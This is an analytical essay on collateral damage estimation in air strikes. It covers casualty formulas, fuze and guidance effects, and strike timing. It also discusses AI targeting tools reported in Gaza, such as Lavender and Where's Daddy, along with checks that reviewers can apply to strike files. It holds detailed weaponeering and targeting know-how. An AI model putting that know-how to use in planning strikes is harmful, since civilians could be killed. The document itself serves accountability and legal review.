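The casualty factor has only two values. For people indoors, it is 1.0 if any part of the building lies within the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it. Suppose a block of flats has 6,000 square feet of floor space and four people per 1,000 square feet. If half the floor space is affected, 12 people are in the affected area. The estimate is 3 casualties if the block lies wholly in the outer half of the radius, but 12 if one corner crosses into the inner half. Moving the aimpoint by a metre could therefore quadruple the estimate without much change in the actual danger. The population figure can also differ between day and night,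 and the decision goes to a higher authority if the estimate is above the casualty threshold.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that analysts should never present the estimate as a precise casualty count. They describe the method as an aid to judgment, and France's joint doctrine centre (CICDE, 2014) calls its version a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework. This is a reasonable description of the mathematics, but it also means that a "low" estimate doesn't establish that an attack is lawful.

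### Ways to shrink the hazard area

The Joint Chiefs recognise five mitigation techniques, most of which have a cost.

- A delay fuze lets the bomb bury itself, or enter the target building, before it explodes. Soil or walls then absorb most of the fragments. A buried bomb also throws out debris from its crater, and a burst inside a building is worse for anyone in there.
- A proximity fuze sets the bomb off in the air. This reduces blast damage to buildings but spreads fragments more effectively over people outdoors.
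- Choosing the direction of attack helps because most fragments and debris fly forward. The aircraft can approach so that they go past the clinic instead of into it, unless air defences make that route too dangerous.
- Shielding means taking account of a wall, a building or dense vegetation between the aimpoint and the people at risk.
- Moving the aimpoint to the far side of the target can take a neighbouring house out of the hazard area, but the bomb may then fail to do its job.

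Software that chooses only between weapon systems, as the DASH-2 tools apparently did, can't recommend most of these. It could recommend the right bomb but still leave its user with an estimate that is valid only for a different fuze.

### The rules on unguided bombs

The US method allows unguided bombs near civilians but makes them progressively harder to justify. Level 2 has no table for them, so the analyst starts at level 3, where a low estimate restricts the crew to a particular aircraft and warhead. If that estimate is high, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for "serious consideration" of using only guided munitions. At level 4 they call unguided bombs "highly discouraged" and reserve them for cases where guided ones are not available. Level 4 still has a table for unguided bombs, and level 5 has casualty factors for them, so a planner can take one through the whole process.

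Guided bombs may be "not available" because a force has run out of them or because it is keeping them for other targets. In the previous section's scarcity example, the post office had no guided bomb only because the software had assigned the last one to the desert bunker. A planner who attributes the shortage only to the size of the stockpile will miss this. The reported use of unguided bombs in Gaza also raises the question of whether guided bombs had run out or were being kept for other targets.

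The tables also allow for error more cautiously for guided bombs than for unguided ones, even though guided bombs are more accurate. For a guided bomb, they use the total error of the least accurate guidance system that can carry the warhead. For an unguided bomb, they use the mean total error for the aircraft that drops it, so a pilot who releases one in worse than average conditions could have a larger error than the estimate assumes.

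When time is short, a controller on the ground, an artillery observer or the aircrew may make a quick "field" estimate, typically by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded mode with increased risk and normally don't authorise level 4 analysis in this mode. In a hurried strike near homes, staff may therefore have no time for the level 4 analysis that would show whether a delay fuze protects the neighbours.

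### What the method leaves out

The estimate leaves out three things that are directly relevant to the choice of bomb. It assumes that weapons and their guidance work as designed, so it excludes the 2 percent of failures in the example above. It doesn't count passers-by, such as people in cars or on foot, whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty. It also doesn't include secondary explosions, in which the bomb sets off fuel or ammunition at the target.

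The Joint Chiefs note that nobody has characterised the effects of debris thrown by blast, although it has caused significant harm in operations. The tables assume rolling terrain and soft soil, but the danger can extend considerably farther on flat, open ground. Aircraft guns of up to 105 mm need no estimate, because the Joint Chiefs attribute their risk to the spread of the rounds rather than the size of each explosion.

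A strike in Mosul, Iraq, on 17 March 2017 shows how much harm a secondary explosion can do. Iraqi troops had seen two Islamic State snipers firing from a two-storey building, and an Iraqi air controller requested a strike. The US-led coalition's approval authority in the city of Erbil agreed, according to Air Force Times' *ISIS largely to blame for deadly March 17 airstrike in Mosul* (2017). It was one of about 80 strikes in Mosul that day. The aircraft dropped a single GBU-38, a satellite-guided bomb carrying 87 kg of explosive, according to The New Arab's *US Mosul airstrike 'killed at least 105 Iraqi civilians'*.

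The coalition task force's *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (CJTF-OIR, 2017) found that staff had chosen the bomb to stop the snipers while limiting other damage. Its burst was confined to the top floor, but it ignited a large quantity of explosives that Islamic State had hidden in the building. The building collapsed, killing both snipers, 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors and four more civilians in a neighbouring building. Another 36 people with reported connections to the building were unaccounted for.

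The coalition's evidence on the cause of the collapse is fairly strong, although it was investigating itself. Investigators found residues of explosives that Islamic State used and that didn't match the bomb's filling. The worst structural damage was away from where the bomb burst, and modelling showed that it was too severe for one GBU-38 to have caused. Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who led the inquiry, said an Iraqi investigation agreed, according to *ISIS-Planted Explosives Caused Civilian Deaths in Mosul Strike* (Garamone, 2017), an article from the Defense Department's news service.

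The finding about civilians is harder to assess. According to the report quoted in WLRN's *Pentagon Blames 105 Civilian Deaths From Mosul Strike On 'Secondary Explosion'* (2017), US personnel "could not have predicted" that dozens of residents were inside. Neither coalition nor Iraqi forces knew about them. The residues don't show whether anyone could have found out, which depends on how long anyone had watched the building and what they had asked people nearby.

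The method can easily miss civilians inside the target building. Its first four levels cover civilians around a military target, and analysts count those inside only if they know that the building also serves civilians or that the enemy is holding people there. If staff wrongly believe that only two snipers are inside, the estimate can be correct at every later step and still leave out more than a hundred people. Accurate delivery did not protect them, because the bomb hit the intended building.

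### Does guidance protect civilians?

For a given target, with the same warhead and good coordinates, a guided bomb puts nearby civilians at less risk than an unguided one. In the table, the house is outside the guided bomb's hazard area but inside the unguided bomb's. The broader claim people often make, that a force using guided weapons is protecting civilians, has several weaknesses.

Warhead size can matter more than guidance. In the table, a guided bomb with a 60 m effects radius endangers the house, while an unguided bomb with a 10 m effects radius doesn't. This doesn't justify buying unguided bombs, since the smaller bomb might be useless against the target. But a reviewer can conclude very little from the word "guided" in a strike file without also reading the line for the warhead.

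Guidance can't correct a mistake in choosing the target. If the wrong house is targeted, a guided bomb will probably destroy it, while an unguided one might miss. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say in a footnote that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. If so, guidance addresses a less common cause of harm.

Guidance helps less when the target's location is uncertain, as in the US strikes on senior Iraqi leaders during the 2003 invasion. The United States made 50 of these strikes, relying partly on signals from the leaders' satellite phones. Human Rights Watch's *Hundreds of Civilian Deaths in Iraq Were Preventable* (2003) reports that none of the strikes killed its intended target and that together they killed dozens of civilians. The phone's maker claimed accuracy only to within 100 m, so the target could be anywhere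 in an area of about 31,400 square metres, according to a text in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). With a coordinate error of 100 m, the guided bomb in the table would have a total error of about 100 m and the unguided bomb about 114 m, so guidance would have reduced the total by only about an eighth.

The Pentagon responded that other sources supported the phone signals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*. Some leaders may also have left before the bombs fell, in which case the coordinates were right but out of date. Still, all 50 strikes failed, which suggests that the supporting intelligence was not good enough for the purpose. Software could easily repeat the mistake if it gives a guided bomb a 0.9 chance of destroying any target, whatever the source of the coordinates, because it will then rank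 the bomb just as highly for a phone signal as for a surveyed building.

A third criticism concerns the number of strikes. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), the law professors Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue that "precise" often means only that a weapon hit what its user intended. They also argue that AI and data analysis widen the set of people and objects that armed forces regard as targets, which may lead to more targets instead of more accurate targeting. They think states increasingly accept some civilian harm as proportionate without first taking the slower precautions the law requires.

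The estimate method could produce this effect. In the table, a house between 55 and 96 m from the aimpoint rules out the unguided bomb but not the guided one. Guidance therefore makes some strikes acceptable that staff would otherwise have restricted, referred upward or abandoned. Suppose, as in the previous section, that the expected civilian harm is 4 for each unguided attack and 1 for each guided attack. If a commander approves ten unguided attacks, the total expected harm is 40. If guidance leads the same commander to approve fifty attacks, the total rises to 50, even though each attack carries a quarter as much expected harm.

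Better estimates can also lead to more strikes. Defense Daily quotes an analysis in favor of recalibrating the US model. Recalibration would correct any underestimates of civilian casualties. It would also correct any overestimates, which would give commanders more freedom of action and let more strikes go ahead.

Defenders of guided weapons reasonably reply that the extra strikes may be lawful and militarily useful, and that the alternative to an air strike may be artillery fire or house-to-house fighting, which can kill more civilians. They argue that the number of strikes depends on the commander's goals and the casualty threshold, so the way to prevent too many strikes is to change those rather than use less accurate bombs. The Defense Department also says that its estimates are rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with data from strikes, according to Defense Daily.

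Evidence from the 2003 war partly supports the defenders. According to VOA, Human Rights Watch said the US-led coalition took great care when attacking targets it had selected in advance, such as government buildings, but criticized its attacks on "emerging" targets. However, the failed leadership strikes also used guided weapons. The difference was probably how much time staff had to study the target, which is a stronger argument for preparation than for guided weapons.

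I would not read much into the total death toll either way. Dorsey and Moffett cite reports of about 1,700 civilian deaths in the recent hostilities in Iran and ask why the number is so high if the systems are so precise. The question is fair, but the total doesn't separate harm per strike from the number of strikes, and there is no comparison with a war fought with other weapons. Their argument that precision widens targeting is plausible, and the arithmetic shows how it could happen, but we have no count of the strikes that went ahead only because a guided weapon was available.

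Those strikes also deserve the closest review, because the neighbours' safety depends on the guidance working. If the house were 150 m away, a bomb that lost its guidance and fell like the unguided one would probably not harm the family. At 70 m the same failure could kill them, and the estimate assumes the guidance will work.

### Checks on a munition recommendation

A reviewer who has the strike file can check the bomb recommendation without access to the classified tables, if the file records the figures used in the estimate.

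- Recalculate the total error. A common sign of trouble is a hazard radius built on the CEP, which covers only half of the bombs, or on the delivery error alone. If nobody recorded a coordinate error, the claimed accuracy means little.
- Find out where the coordinates came from. A guided bomb paired with a phone signal or an old map reference deserves suspicion, even if its delivery error is a few metres.
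- Compare the recommended warhead with the next smaller one. If the smaller one would have produced the wanted effect with fewer people in the hazard area, somebody should have written down why they rejected it. If it never appeared among the options, the software or the weaponeer may have searched too narrowly.
- For an unguided bomb, look for the level at which the estimate came out low and the reason for not using a guided one. "None available" should lead to a check of the stock on that date and of the targets that received the remaining guided bombs.
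- Match the estimate to the weapon that the crew actually loaded, including the number of bombs and the fuze setting. A low estimate for one bomb with a delay fuze doesn't cover two bombs that burst on impact.
- When the estimate is low only at level 4, ask who might have been outdoors. A queue at the clinic door can make the estimate wrong even if every wall stays standing.
- Ask what evidence showed that there were no civilians *inside* the target, and whether anyone considered stored fuel or explosives. An empty box on the form may mean that staff looked and found nothing, or that nobody looked.
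- Repeat the hazard calculation with the guidance switched off, using the delivery error of an unguided bomb. If homes then fall inside the hazard area, the file should contain the weapon's failure rate and some account of where a failed bomb would probably land.
- If software ranked the options, get the scores of the runners-up. A less harmful bomb that lost by a small margin on price or speed points to a fault in the weights, and the same fault will have affected other targets in the same plan.

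## Choosing when to strike

Changing the time of an attack can protect civilians as much as changing the bomb. In the casualty formula from the previous section, a building's floor area and casualty factor stay the same all day, but the number of people per 1,000 square feet can be twenty times higher at noon than at midnight.

The first four levels of the US estimate mostly ignore the time of a strike, since a house in the hazard area counts whether or not its residents are home. Analysts calculate separate figures for different times only at level 5.

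### Day and night figures

For level 5, the Joint Chiefs of Staff provide a form that lists more than two dozen types of building, from village houses to stadiums. The form has spaces for each type's population density during the day, at night and during "episodic" events such as religious holidays, but the published version is blank. Regional commands tell a US government laboratory which density tables they need most. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Geography* describes the tables as probability estimates of how many people are in a building, produced with statistics and machine learning.

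For each period, the analyst applies the formula to every affected building, adds up the results and rounds the total up to a whole number. If only the night total is within the casualty threshold, the estimate is "low" with the restriction "Night attack only". If only the day total is within it, the restriction is "Day attack only". Another restriction bars attacks during a particular event.

Suppose the target is an army radio station with an office block and a family house nearby. Both buildings lie in the outer half of the hazard radius, so each has a casualty factor of 0.25. All the figures are invented.

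| | Office block | Family house |
|---|---|---|
| Total floor area (sq ft) | 15,000 | 2,400 |
| Share affected | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Affected area (sq ft) | 6,000 | 2,400 |
| People per 1,000 sq ft by day | 4 | 2 |
| People per 1,000 sq ft by night | 0.2 | 5 |
| Casualty factor | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Estimate by day | 6 | 1.2 |
| Estimate by night | 0.3 | 3 |

With a threshold of 2, the office alone would lead to "Night attack only" and the house alone to "Day attack only". Together they give 8 by day and 4 by night, so the case would go to a higher authority. With a threshold of 4, the strike could go ahead at night. Night gives the lower total, but 3 of the 3.3 expected casualties would be in the family house. A commander who saw just "Night attack only" would have little reason to ask for an aimpoint farther from the house.

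The office density is realistic. A US rule on energy use in buildings, reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.434.513 Occupancy*, assumes one person per 275 square feet of office, or 3.6 per 1,000. The rule also gives a percentage of occupants for each hour of the day. The casualty worksheet is much coarser, using broad day and night periods. Commands may set these periods to suit local habits, but by default "day" runs from the start of morning nautical twilight, well before sunrise, to the end of evening nautical twilight, well after sunset. Under that default, a restaurant would have the same figure at eight on a winter evening as at three in the morning.

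Density also varies a good deal among buildings of the same type. Oak Ridge calculates low, middle and high densities for each type. For Tokyo schools by day, the middle figure is about 1 person per 1,000 square feet and the high figure is about 15. The worksheet has room for only one density per period. The Joint Chiefs say the densities are based on standard maximums, which should make the estimates cautious, at least when people use a building in the usual way.

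In a war, people often don't use buildings in the usual way. *What the People are Within, the Buildings Express Without*, an abstract about the Oak Ridge project, calls variation in how people use space the greatest challenge in estimating occupancy, partly because researchers start from their own cultural assumptions. If 40 displaced people were sleeping in the affected part of the office block, which no standard table for offices would show, the night estimate for that building would be about 10 instead of 0.3.

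There is little public evidence on how accurate the estimates are. Marc Garlasco, military adviser to the Dutch civilian-protection group PAX, told Defense Daily that the Pentagon had not reconciled predicted with actual civilian casualties in the more than 20 years he had worked on the subject. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether, for example, the night figures for homes are too low. The method is still taught. An August 2026 course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff lists the casualty estimation worksheet among its materials.

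### A headquarters by night, a home by day

A Belgian teaching slide gives the example of a strike on a military headquarters in Tripoli, Libya, with a Mk-82, a bomb in the 500-pound class. The casualty estimate is 250 by day and 12 by night, a 95 percent reduction with the same bomb, and the instruction is "Night time attack only". The figures are probably illustrative, since the target number is an obvious placeholder. If the instructor was following the US rule, the casualty threshold must have been at least 12 and below 250.

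A night strike also suits the stated aim of degrading the enemy's ability to command attacks on civilians in the city, because the building and its equipment are still there after the office workers leave. If the aim had been to kill the headquarters staff, a night strike might have missed many of them, and the commander would have had to weigh that against the lower number of civilians at risk.

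For a family home, the same rule favours striking by day. One Oak Ridge model calculates its daytime figure for homes by subtracting the adults who are at work and the children who are at school. If the house is the target because a wanted man lives there, his relatives also count in full, since the casualty factor is 1.0 for a target with a civilian use. For the house in the table, the estimate would be 12 by night and 5 by day.

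Night is also when the wanted man is most likely to be at home. An attacker can strike a headquarters after civilians have gone home, because the target stays in place. But the civilians in a house keep roughly the same hours as the wanted man, so the more confident the attacker is that the man is there, the more people are likely to die with him.

Under a 2013 US policy on strikes outside areas of active hostilities, US forces could strike only if they were nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *2016 US Presidential Policy Guidance redacted version*. A strike on an occupied family home at night could hardly meet that standard, however well the target was tracked. The Trump administration replaced the policy in 2017.

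### How estimates go out of date

The Joint Chiefs call collateral damage estimates "perishable". Their inputs age at very different rates, and the formal rules cover only some of them.

The 90-day rule on imagery makes sense for walls and roads, but 90 days is much too long for tracking people. An image taken 89 days ago triggers no warning, although a family could have moved into a vacant building the day after it was taken. Old population data is also a problem. Oak Ridge's researchers say they have no formal way to discount it and rely on experts to judge when it is too old.

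Staff can replace the standard density with a refined estimate if a commander on the ground has current information. The Joint Chiefs say this estimate is valid only while staff maintain positive identification of the target and pattern-of-life data, meaning the observed habits of the people there. For example, an estimate of two people at ten in the morning lapses when the surveillance aircraft leaves.

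Even careful observation can miss people. Suppose children visit a house on one morning in ten, at random. Five mornings of watching would miss them 59 percent of the time, and two weeks would miss them 23 percent of the time. A watch from Sunday to Thursday would miss a Friday gathering. Observers outside also can't see people who stay indoors, such as a bedridden grandparent or a family afraid to go out.

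Observation also changes which people the estimate includes. Under the method, analysts leave out passers-by they cannot predict, but they must account for predictable gatherings such as rush-hour traffic, a parade or a football match. If they watch a street for a week, they may learn to predict a crowd they would otherwise have left out, which raises the estimate. A low estimate from staff who have barely observed a place therefore deserves less trust than a somewhat higher one from staff who know it well.

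An estimate for a moving target can be out of date within seconds. The Joint Chiefs ask analysts to allow for the target's speed and manoeuvres, the time between clearance and launch, and the weapon's time of flight. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the crew launches a missile 20 seconds after clearance, and the missile flies for 30 seconds. The car covers 750 metres between clearance and impact.

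If the hazard radius is 55 m, the crew needs a stretch of road with no house within 55 m. The car would cross a clear stretch of 400 m in 27 seconds, so whoever approves the strike has to do so while the car is at least 350 m short of it. If the driver then stops early, the missile may hit the car beside a home. The method assumes the weapon can update its aimpoint in flight, which keeps the missile on the car but doesn't protect people nearby. The analyst also can't count on the car to absorb fragments as a substantial building would.

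### The cost of delay

For a man at a house, the main problem is usually the time between the last sighting and the explosion. Suppose his visits last two hours on average, and he is equally likely to leave at any moment, however long he has already been there. The chance that he is still there $t$ hours after the last sighting is

$$P(t) = e^{-t/2}$$

This gives 61 percent after one hour and 22 percent after three. Suppose also that five relatives stay in the house throughout and that the strike kills everyone inside. The expected number of civilian deaths per intended death is then $5/P(t)$.

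| Time since last sighting | Chance he is still there | Civilian deaths per intended death |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5 |
| 5 minutes | 96% | 5.2 |
| 1 hour | 61% | 8.2 |
| 3 hours | 22% | 22.4 |

Ten such strikes after three hours would kill 50 relatives and, on average, about two of the ten wanted men. The collateral damage estimate of five deaths per strike would be correct, but the delay reduces the expected military advantage, so a proportionality judgment made at the time of the sighting may not hold three hours later.

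The result depends on when people tend to leave. A three-hour delay makes little difference if a man always sleeps at home until six, since he is about as likely to be there at three in the morning as at midnight, but a man who visits for exactly two hours will certainly be gone three hours after he arrives. The formula describes an irregular visitor, and staff would need pattern-of-life data to know which case they face.

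This calculation supports the case for faster software. A tool that cuts the delay from three hours to one reduces the expected civilian deaths per intended death from 22 to 8. Looking again five minutes before impact lowers the figure further, to 5.2, however long the planning took, provided that the observer can recognise the man.

Even an imperfect check helps. Suppose observers correctly confirm his presence 90 percent of the time when he is there, but wrongly confirm it 10 percent of the time when he has left. After three hours, a confirmation raises the chance that he is present from 22 to 72 percent, and the ratio falls from 22 to about 7. Requiring confirmation also stops the strike in roughly seven cases out of ten, mostly because he has left.

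### How a scheduling tool can pick a harmful hour

Suppose it is six in the evening, and a program has to schedule a strike on a house where a wanted man lives with five relatives. It can choose from four slots, again with invented figures. The last column is the expected number of civilian deaths per intended death if nobody checks the house again before the strike.

| Slot | Chance he is home | Relatives expected at home | Aircraft | Civilian deaths per intended death |
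|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 p.m. | 70% | 4 | Diverted from another task | 5.7 |
| 11 p.m. | 85% | 5 | Already overhead | 5.9 |
| 3 a.m. | 95% | 5 | Extra flight | 5.3 |
| 10 a.m. | 60% | 1 | Extra flight | 1.7 |

A program that minimises waiting time picks seven in the evening. One that makes the best use of aircraft picks eleven at night, the slot with the worst ratio of the four. One that maximises the chance of finding the target at home picks three in the morning. None of them picks ten in the morning, when the ratio is less than a third of that in any other slot.

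It is reasonable to seek certainty that the target is home, since a strike on a house he has left kills civilians without hitting him. That is why the 3 a.m. slot does slightly better than the other two evening and night slots. But the program's score doesn't account for the absence of four relatives in the morning unless somebody has included their movements. An alert that a man has reached home, such as the Israeli tracking tool Where's Daddy reportedly gave, has the same bias towards hours when families are in.

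The 10 a.m. slot looks weak because the man has a 60 percent chance of being in the house. If a crew checks first and strikes only when he is there, his absence leads to a cancelled strike instead of a failed one, and the expected civilian deaths per intended death fall from 1.7 to 1. A tool that assumes no check before weapon release will underrate the hours when a check would help most.

The problem gets worse when software such as Fire Factory, the Israeli scheduling system, plans many strikes together and the force can't make them all in one night. Suppose 40 targets are marked "Night attack only" and the force can make 25 strikes a night. If the software treats the restriction as a firm limit, 15 targets wait until the next night. If it treats the restriction as a preference, with a small penalty for breaking it, and rewards the number of strikes completed in 24 hours, it may move those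 15 into daylight. The plan would look good to a reviewer because it assigns all 40 strikes within a day.

### Whether to wait

The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual includes adjusting the timing of an attack among feasible precautions, according to Just Security's *DOD’s Unbalanced Stance on Precautions Against Harming Civilians*. The case for waiting is strongest for fixed military sites. A headquarters that stays in place loses little value as a target over twelve hours, and in the Tripoli example waiting that long reduces the estimate by 238 people.

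When the target is a person, the choice between striking now and waiting depends on whether another opportunity will come. Suppose staff have confirmed that the man is at home with his five relatives. If they wait, there is a 50 percent chance that they will find him within a month at a place where a strike would kill one civilian. Striking now would cause one intended death and five civilian deaths. Waiting would cause, on average, half an intended death and half a civilian death. Striking now therefore adds half an intended death and 4.5 civilian deaths, or nine civilian deaths for each additional intended death. A commander who assumes a ratio of five to one is underestimating the civilian deaths per additional success.

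Waiting can also lead to civilian deaths. If the man would go on to organise an attack that kills ten people, a 50 percent chance of missing him adds five expected deaths, slightly more than waiting would prevent. This argument requires evidence about that man and that attack, because almost any member of an armed group might do harm eventually.

Another objection to waiting is that it can endanger the attacker's own forces. An aircraft that circles for an hour over a defended city may be shot down, and soldiers under fire can't wait for a school day to end. The Joint Chiefs say that nobody should use the estimate method as the sole justification for delaying fire on a lawful military target, and that the method does not limit self-defence. These limits are reasonable, because troops in danger should not be kept from firing by an analyst's worksheet alone. Just Security, criticising the manual,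 says the department seems to accept *any* risk of military disadvantage as a reason to skip a precaution, which would make the duty to take precautions very weak.

The objection is stronger in some places than in others. Gazan militants have no real air defences, and aircraft watch the territory almost constantly, according to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank. Danger to aircrew is therefore a poor reason for refusing to wait or look again there, although danger to ground troops may be a good one. Against a state with working air defences, each extra pass over the target carries a real risk. The file on a strike should name the specific threat that made waiting too dangerous, because danger is possible in every war.

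### Keeping an approval current

An approval to strike should expire, and US policy on strikes against terrorist suspects has recognised this. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) reports that operational plans had to state how long the authority to act would last. Under the later *Presidential Policy Memorandum*, each country plan is to give the duration of its approval. Because these limits apply to whole plans, they don't stop a crew from acting on a three-hour-old sighting on the first day of a valid authority.

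Each strike needs a time window based on how quickly its own facts change. The visitor stays two hours on average, so the chance that he is still there falls below 90 percent after about 13 minutes. If the commander wants at least 90 percent confidence, an approval without a fresh sighting should lapse after 13 minutes. The window for the headquarters might be several hours long, but the staff should define it in clock times instead of as "night". Otherwise, an aircraft delayed until dawn could arrive at the same time as the office workers while the staff still think of the attack as a night strike.

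The person who approves the strike should also specify what the crew or an observer must confirm just before release. For an attack on a home, confirming that the target is present is not enough, because the number of relatives there matters just as much. If the estimate assumed one relative, somebody has to look for signs of others, and the approval should state the number above which the attack stops. The observer also needs a direct line to someone who can stop the attack, so that a report that children have arrived gets through in time.

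Software could attach the time of the last sighting to each recommendation, withdraw an approval when the window closes, and require a new estimate whenever it moves a strike to another hour. These functions do not need advanced AI, but they do require developers to treat a change of time as a change to the attack itself, because an approval for ten in the morning is not based on an estimate of who will be in the house at three the next morning.

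The law also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack in certain cases when the facts change, but a crew can do so only if somebody is still watching the target. A reviewer should therefore compare the recorded times of the last confirmed sighting, the casualty estimate, the approval and the impact. If the impact came two hours after the sighting and nobody recorded checking again, the staff were guessing who was inside. If the tool changed the strike time after the commander approved it, the reviewer should find out whether anyone recalculated the casualty estimate for the new time and whether the commander knew about the change.

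## Cheap bombs and strikes on homes in Gaza

Israel began bombing Gaza on 7 October 2023, shortly after Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. The best-known account of how Israeli officers chose targets, bombs and strike times in the following weeks is *‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. In it, intelligence officers describe attacks on low-ranking militants at home, usually at night, with unguided bombs and a fixed allowance for civilian deaths. The Israeli military denies much of this account.

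### What the six officers could know

Abraham's sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), published in parallel, relies on the same six accounts, which Abraham's outlets shared with the newspaper before publication. The Guardian's additional sources described targeting in earlier wars, so its report does not independently confirm Abraham's findings on Gaza, although it is sometimes taken to do so.

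The most quoted claim, that an officer spent 20 seconds reviewing each target, comes from one officer describing his own work. +972 attributes both this claim and the remark that "the machine did it coldly" to a senior officer it calls B., but the Guardian attributes them to different people.

Officers in these jobs would know what instructions they received, what checks they made and how many civilian deaths they were allowed to accept. They would know less about other units, and they could not know how many people the strikes killed because, by their own account, the army had stopped checking the results of attacks on junior men. Several defended parts of the system, which makes it less likely that the group simply set out to discredit the software. B., for example, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

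### From a score to a bomb

According to the officers, a program called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learned the characteristics of known members and looked for them in the rest of the population. Staff set the score above which a man became a potential target. Four of the six officers said the list of potential targets held 37,000 names at its peak. Another system, the Gospel, lists buildings and other structures to attack (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

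About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender 90 percent accurate. The army then approved the list for general use, and officers no longer had to look at the evidence behind a name. The sample was large enough that, even with only 300 names, chance alone would usually shift the result by no more than about three percentage points.

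The checkers' standard for a correct answer is less clear. +972 says they checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed many people who never fought. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers, so the program may have learned to flag people like them.

The 90 percent figure also applied only to the cut-off score in use when staff drew the sample. B. said that on days when they ran out of targets, they lowered the cut-off and attacked. The error rate among the names this added was probably above 10 percent, because people with lower scores look less like known militants. Even at 10 percent, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 men who did not belong on it.

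The Guardian reported that prewar US and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. If 90 percent of the 37,000 names had been right, Lavender would have correctly identified 33,300 militants, more than the highest estimate. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, and the estimates were rough, so this does not disprove the 90 percent figure. But the figure would mean that Lavender had identified nearly every militant in Gaza.

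B. spent his 20 seconds listening to check whether the person on the phone was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check could catch a phone that a woman was now using, but not one that a militant had given to his son or brother. B. said such handovers caused most of Lavender's mistakes. He also said that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage, which the 20 seconds did not include.

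Other programs, including one called Where's Daddy, then tracked thousands of listed men at once and alerted an officer when one entered his family home. The officers said the army preferred to attack men at home because its databases could easily link each man to a house, whereas finding him during military activity was harder. People, sometimes of fairly low rank, decided whom to track. One officer said he had added about 1,200 names in a day on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

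Three of the sources described a rule of using unguided bombs on junior men so that the air force could keep its expensive ones. This rule also affected whose home the army attacked. Killing one man in a high-rise would have required a costlier "floor bomb" with more limited effects, which the army did not want to spend on a junior target. If he lived in a building with only a few floors, officers could destroy the whole building with everyone in it.

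The number of civilian deaths the army would accept depended on the target's rank. Two sources said it accepted up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant in the first weeks, though it had previously accepted none for such men. On several occasions it approved more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. One source said it accepted about 300 in an attack on Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade, even though it knew only roughly where he was. +972 cites General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the US-led campaign against Islamic State, who said he had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians and that his usual limit for a low-level commander was zero.

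To apply such a limit, officers needed an estimate of how many people were in the house. According to the full text of the investigation, reposted by Transcend, software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. For a house with ten pre-war residents in a half-empty neighbourhood, it estimated five people. To save time, nobody watched the houses to check the estimates.

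Several hours could then pass before the bomb fell. In one case, officers understood that a man was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. By then he had moved elsewhere with his family, but two other families with children were still inside. The calculation in the previous section shows that a delay like this matters a great deal unless the man reliably sleeps at home. One source said that targets sometimes went to sleep underground without anyone knowing.

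Some of the delay may have been routine. B. said the air force came at 5 a.m. to bomb "all the houses that we had marked". If that was normal practice, a man who set off an alert at eight in the evening would have had nine hours to leave, however quickly the software worked.

### The Israeli military's reply

The military responded in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It called some of the claims baseless and said others reflected a misunderstanding of its directives and international law.

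The army said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. It said its information systems only help analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's further restrictions.

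On civilian deaths, the military said that officers assess the expected military advantage and collateral damage for each target and do not approve strikes by category. It said they use various methods to make the estimate as accurate as circumstances allow, and do not attack when the expected harm is excessive, which commanders judge on the information available before the strike, not on the results. It also said that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, that this policy did not change during the war, and that it investigates exceptional incidents. It accused Hamas of placing fighters and equipment among civilians and using them as human shields. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

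The Israeli military said that officers choose a munition for operational and humanitarian reasons, after considering the structure, its surroundings and the possible effects on civilians nearby. It described unguided bombs as standard weapons in developed militaries, and said that trained pilots drop them at a release point calculated by the aircraft, which makes them highly precise. It also said that the clear majority of the munitions it used in strikes were guided.

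Much of this reply concerns what the army's directives require, whereas the officers describe what they did. Both accounts can be true if some units skipped required steps. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds them partly compatible. It suggests that these tools could be a reasonable starting point if enough analysts examined their output, so the question is what happened after the tools produced it.

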